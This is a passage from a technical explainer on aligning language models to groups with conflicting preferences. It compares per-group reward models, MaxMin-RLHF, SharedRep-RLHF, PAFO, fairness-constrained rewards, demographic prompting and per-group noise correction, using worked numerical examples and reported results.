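This model had a lower error in every demographic group than the models it was compared with, including a version of jury learning, on 107,620 texts that 17,172 people had rated for toxicity. A fine-tuned Llama model did better on the DICES safety ratings, where demographics predicted little. The results don't isolate the value of group information, because the model also represents each annotator individually. In four of the five datasets, 85% to 92% of annotators appeared in both the training and test data.

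### One reward per group

A coarser option is to fit a separate reward model to each group's comparisons. In the invented pool, members choose their own group's preferred reply on contested pairs 90% of the time. A reward fitted to A's choices has a gap of $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ in favour of A's reply, and one fitted to B's choices has a gap of −2.20. The pooled reward has a single gap of 0.66, which doesn't show that the groups disagree.

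Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, tested this approach under the name Preference-Aware RLHF. They simulated 60 raters, of whom 20 liked concise replies, 20 liked detailed ones and 20 liked technical ones. A clustering method sorted the raters by the replies they had preferred, without using the true groups. The team then minimised the Bradley-Terry loss separately in each cluster $k$:

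$$L_k = -\sum_{i \in k} \log \sigma\big(r_k(x_i, y_i^{\text{chosen}}) - r_k(x_i, y_i^{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

Accuracy at predicting choices rose from 46.9% with one reward to 67.9% with three. The difference between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 percentage points to 9.6.

Gopinadh and colleagues call one group the majority and the others minorities, but all three groups were the same size. The experiment therefore shows that a single reward fits conflicting preferences badly, but not that it fits smaller groups worse. The single reward did worse than random guessing, so it was an easy baseline to beat. The team did not train a language model on any of the rewards.

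Someone who wants one language model for everybody must still combine the groups' rewards. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains the model $\pi$ for whichever group is worst off:

$$\max_\pi \min_u \Big\{ \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \Big\}$$

Here $u$ ranges over the groups, and the second term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose each group gives its preferred reply a score of 2.20 and the other a score of 0. If the model writes the reply that group A prefers with probability $p$, A's average reward is $2.20p$ and B's is $2.20(1-p)$. The smaller of the two is highest when $p$ is 0.5, so the model writes each reply half the time, even though B is only 30% of the pool.

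This result depends on where each group's scale starts. Comparisons determine the gaps between scores but not their level, so an analyst could add 2.20 to both of B's scores without changing any predicted choice. A's score would then never be higher than B's, so MaxMin would optimise for A alone, and with $\tau = 1$ the model would write A's reply 90% of the time. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves more generally that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' rewards (plus a constant) rank replies independently of such arbitrary choices. This rules out MaxMin unless developers fix each group's zero point by convention, for instance by setting its average reward under the starting model to zero.

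### Why MaxMin weakens for small groups

MaxMin, which is meant to protect minorities, works worst when they are small. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated an experiment from the original MaxMin work, in which a majority likes positive film reviews and a minority likes concise ones. As the minority's share of the data fell, the finished model scored worse by the minority's standard. The method came close to treating the groups equally only when the minority's share reached about 20%.

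The reason is that MaxMin learns each group's reward only from that group's labels. If the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features, the error in the estimated weights $\hat\theta_u$ for a group with $N_u$ labels is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most about

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{N_u}}$$

where $C$ is a constant, and the expression leaves out a small regularisation term. In a dataset of 10,000 labels, a group with a 20% share supplies 2,000, and its bound is 2.2 times what it would be with all 10,000. A group with a 1% share supplies 100, and its bound is ten times as large. MaxMin then optimises the language model against this poorly estimated reward. It may even misjudge which group is worst off.

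Mukherjee and colleagues try to fix this by letting groups share part of the reward. Their method, SharedRep-RLHF, writes group $u$'s reward as

$$r_u(x,y) = \phi(x,y)^\top B\, w_u$$

where $\phi$ is a numerical description of the prompt and reply. Everyone's labels train the matrix $B$, which picks out a few traits such as correctness or brevity, and the vector $w_u$ contains the weight that group $u$ puts on each trait. The method then applies the MaxMin objective to these rewards. In the invented pool, A's many labels would help to estimate B's reward on the 80% of pairs where the groups agree.

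The table shows how the finished model's replies scored, on average, by the minority's standard. In the review task, everyone liked concise reviews and the minority also liked positive ones. In the maths task, everyone valued correct answers, but the majority wanted brief solutions and the minority wanted each step explained.

| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
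|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

SharedRep helps most when the minority is very small. On reviews, cutting the minority's share from 20% to 1% lowered the minority's score by 12% under MaxMin and by 5% under SharedRep. But on maths, separate rewards did better than SharedRep once the minority reached 15%, perhaps because the shared traits couldn't fully capture the minority's preferences. MaxMin's lowest maths score was at 5% rather than 1%, so something other than group size also affected the results. All the groups were simulated, and their preferences followed a formula.

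Mukherjee and colleagues also derive an error bound for SharedRep in which the size of the whole dataset, $N$, replaces $N_u$. This bound seems too low, because it would give a group that had supplied no labels the same guarantee as the largest group, even though its weights $w_u$ could not be estimated from the data. Sharing reduces the number of labels a group needs to supply, but the group still needs to supply some.

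### One model that learns from several

A related approach trains specialists and then merges them. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, start with a reward model trained on everyone, which mostly reflects the majority. They continue training copies of it on each minority's comparisons. A final "student" model then learns from both the recorded choices and the specialists:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{BT}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{distill}}$$

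The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The second penalises differences between the student's choice probabilities and those of the specialist for the annotator's group. Once trained, the student no longer needs a group label, but it needs the user's ID and some of their past choices.

The team tested PAFO on two datasets of users with common and rare preferences. In Personal-LLM, the minority was the 15% of users whose preferences had the least support. In DSP, it was the users with any of three preference types, each held by 5% of users. The table shows how often each model predicted users' choices correctly.

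| Reward model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, one reward for all | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Personalised by user | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Minority specialist only | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

The standard model's 31.5% accuracy for minorities is well below chance, as expected when a model learns the majority's taste and applies it to people who want the opposite. PAFO more than doubled this figure and barely reduced accuracy for the majority. But most of the gain came from personalisation, and the specialists added less than five points on each dataset. The student also remained 8 to 12 points less accurate for minorities than their own specialist, so a single model still misses some of their preferences.

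### A fairness constraint on a single reward

The least detailed option keeps one reward for everyone but limits how unequally it fits the groups. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, solve

$$\min_\phi \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; L_{\text{BT}}(\phi) + \lambda^\top C(\phi)$$

where $\phi$ now stands for the reward model's parameters, $C$ measures violations of a fairness rule and the weights $\lambda$ grow while violations persist. One version of the rule, demographic parity, looks at the probability that the reward model gives to each annotator's actual choice. The average of these probabilities must be nearly the same in every group.

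In the invented pool, a single reward that gives A's reply a probability $p$ on contested pairs satisfies this rule exactly only if $p$ averages 0.5. A higher average fits A's choices better and B's worse. The constraint would therefore raise the probability of B's preferred reply from 34% to 50%, by making the reward favor neither group's replies on religion. The reward would then reflect neither group's view, and developers couldn't tell this result from a lack of interest in the subject.

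Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM and tested them on BBQ, a benchmark that tests whether models fill gaps in a text with stereotypes. For a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, demographic parity training lowered the bias score on ambiguous questions from 14.7 to 6.8, while accuracy on those questions fell from 63.9% to 63.2%. The baseline was the original language model, so training on PRISM may account for some of the improvement. More importantly, BBQ measures stereotypes about the groups described in its questions, not whether the reward better predicts the choices of outnumbered annotator groups.

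The theoretical guarantee also weakens for small groups. It contains an error term proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group, so the term doubles if that group is a quarter as large.

### What developers must know about annotators

All these methods require some information about who made each choice. The average reward across users can't be inferred from anonymous choices, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* works out how much extra information about annotators helps.

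Like repeated questions, linking two choices to the same person shows how much preferences vary between people. The method uses that variance to partly correct the estimated average. The correction is approximate and becomes less accurate as the groups' preferences differ more.

With one choice from every type of user on every pair, developers can find the best single model exactly by training only on the pairs where all types make the same choice. Suppose one member of A and one of B judge each pair in the invented pool. On a contested pair, both choose A's reply 9% of the time, when B's member departs from their usual view, and both choose B's reply 9% of the time, when A's member does. The log of the ratio is zero, which is the sum of the two groups' gaps, 2.20 and −2.20. On a pair where the groups agree, the chances are 81% and 1%, and the log of their ratio is 4.39, again the sum of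 the two gaps. If the panel were instead drawn at random from the same pool, its unanimous choices would nearly always favour A, because A would supply most of the panel.

The method discards 82% of the contested pairs. The paper proves that with more than three types of user, no loss that skips the reward model can use the disagreements and still be guaranteed to find the best model. Developers can avoid discarding these pairs by training one reward model per type, averaging the rewards and relabelling the data with the average.

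One test simulated three types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Training a reward model on unanimous choices raised its agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. However, the researchers redrew the simulated choices for each pair until all three types agreed, and real annotators can't be asked to judge the same pair an unlimited number of times.

### Recording a split does not settle it

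With separate rewards, developers can see that A and B disagree, but they must still decide what the model writes. The table shows the results of applying several rules to a contested pair, with $\tau = 1$ and a starting model that is equally likely to write either reply.

| Rule | How often the model writes B's preferred reply |
|---|---|
| Fit one reward to all the raw choices | 34% |
| Average the two rewards in proportion to group size | 29% |
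| Average the two rewards equally | 50% |
| MaxMin, with both scales starting at the same point | 50% |
| One reward that fits both groups equally well | 50% |
| Use the reward of each user's own group | 90% for members of B, 10% for members of A |

The proportional average has a gap of $0.7 \times 2.20 - 0.3 \times 2.20 = 0.88$, and it gives B less than ordinary pooling does. Modelling a minority separately therefore doesn't protect it unless developers also choose a rule that protects it. The equal rules give B half the replies even though B is 30% of the pool, and members of A could reasonably object. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* favours the proportional average but describes the choice as a social and policy question. If annotators have authority in Coyne's sense, a representative body should make that choice.

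Only the last rule gives most people in both groups what they want, and it requires the system to know each user's group.

### Whom demographic prompting helps

Developers with too few labels from a group may try to simulate the group through demographic prompting, which means asking a language model to judge a text as, say, a Black woman would. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared the politeness, intimacy and offensiveness ratings that 23 open-weight models predicted for each group with the ratings that annotators from that group had given.

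Without a profile, the models matched White and college-educated annotators best. Adding a profile to instruction-tuned models, the kind used in chatbots, had almost no effect on average. But it improved the match with White annotators, men, and people with a high-school or college education, and worsened it for Black and Asian annotators, women, and people with graduate degrees. The match worsened most for Black annotators on offensiveness, by 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is equivalent to moving about 30% of the predicted ratings one step further from the real ones on a five-point scale.

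The profiles seem to trigger stereotypes. On an offensiveness scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 above the general average, but their profile raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women rated comments only 0.003 above average, but their profile raised ratings by 0.039. Asian annotators gave below-average politeness ratings, yet their profile raised the models' ratings. Profiles helped for every group with the same models before instruction tuning, so that training may be responsible.

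In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tried every combination of the traits recorded in five datasets. On toxicity, four of five models agreed better with human raters when the prompt included the right traits. Agreement for the best model, Mistral, rose from 0.276 to 0.323, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On politeness, four of the five did best with no traits, and adding race lowered Llama's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252.

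Kamruzzaman and colleagues found that agreement peaked with one to three traits and fell with the full profile. Chance may explain part of this pattern. Eight traits form 28 pairs and 56 triples but only one full profile, so the best pair or triple is more likely to score well by luck. Even so, a developer can't assume that a more detailed description produces a more faithful simulation.

Rewards trained on a group's real labels avoid these invented differences, but they still describe an average. Applying that average to each member is the ecological fallacy, and a religious user who wants a secular reply would get the wrong one most of the time. Developers would also have to ask users about their religion or infer it, perhaps from a name or a phrase. The survey questions that Fleisig's team used and the clusters that Gopinadh's team found reduce the need for demographic data. PAFO doesn't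 use group labels once deployed, but a record of a user's past choices can reveal just as much.

### Correcting slips inside a group

Separate rewards still need noise correction, because a group's own labels contain slips. Suppose members of B choose against their own settled view 30% of the time, perhaps because the task is not in their first language, while members of A do so 10% of the time. The slips make B's preference look weaker than it is, so B's reward gap shrinks from −2.20 to $\ln(0.3/0.7) = -0.85$. The proportional average then moves from 0.88 to 1.28, and with $\tau = 1$ the model writes B's reply 22% of the time instead of 29%.

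An intermediate option is to correct each group's labels with that group's own slip rate, estimated by asking its members the same questions twice. In this example, B's members would contradict themselves on 42% of repeated pairs, which implies a slip rate of 30%. On contested pairs, 30% of B's labels favour A's reply, and the corrected share is $(0.30-0.30)/(1-0.60) = 0$. The same correction brings A's share for its own reply to 100%. Combining the two in proportion to group size gives 70% for A's reply and 30% for B's, whatever the two slip rates were. This correction helps a careless minority, while one based on the pool's consensus would further reduce the minority's influence.

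NUTMEG, the model from Ivey and colleagues that compares annotators with their own group's label, comes close to this idea. But that label is still a consensus, so the model can mistake a minority view within the group for error. Suppose a fifth of B's members side with A on every contested pair, and everyone slips 10% of the time. Those dissenters would depart from B's consensus on 90% of contested pairs. B's average error rate on those pairs would be $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.26$, mostly because the dissenters hold a different view. Repeated questions would still give the correct slip rate of 10%, since the dissenters are as consistent as everyone else.

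SharedRep, PAFO and Preference-Aware RLHF fit each group's choices as recorded, without correcting them for noise. Testing whether correction helps would need a preference dataset that records people's groups and asks them some questions more than once. The test could train each group's reward on raw labels, on labels corrected against the pool, and on labels corrected against members' own repeated answers. It could then compare how well the three versions predict new choices that the same person made consistently when asked again.

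Small groups' preferences would still be hard to estimate. The correction divides by $1-2e$, where $e$ is the slip rate, so at a rate of 30% it multiplies random errors in the observed shares by 2.5. If B supplies only ten labels on a topic, its observed share has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, which the correction increases to 36. Developers could pool information across groups, as SharedRep does, or collect more labels from B.

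If B's members contradict themselves because they barely care which reply they get, the correction also makes a slight preference look like a strong one shared by the whole group. Developers would need a "no preference" option here too, or a question about how much the choice matters.
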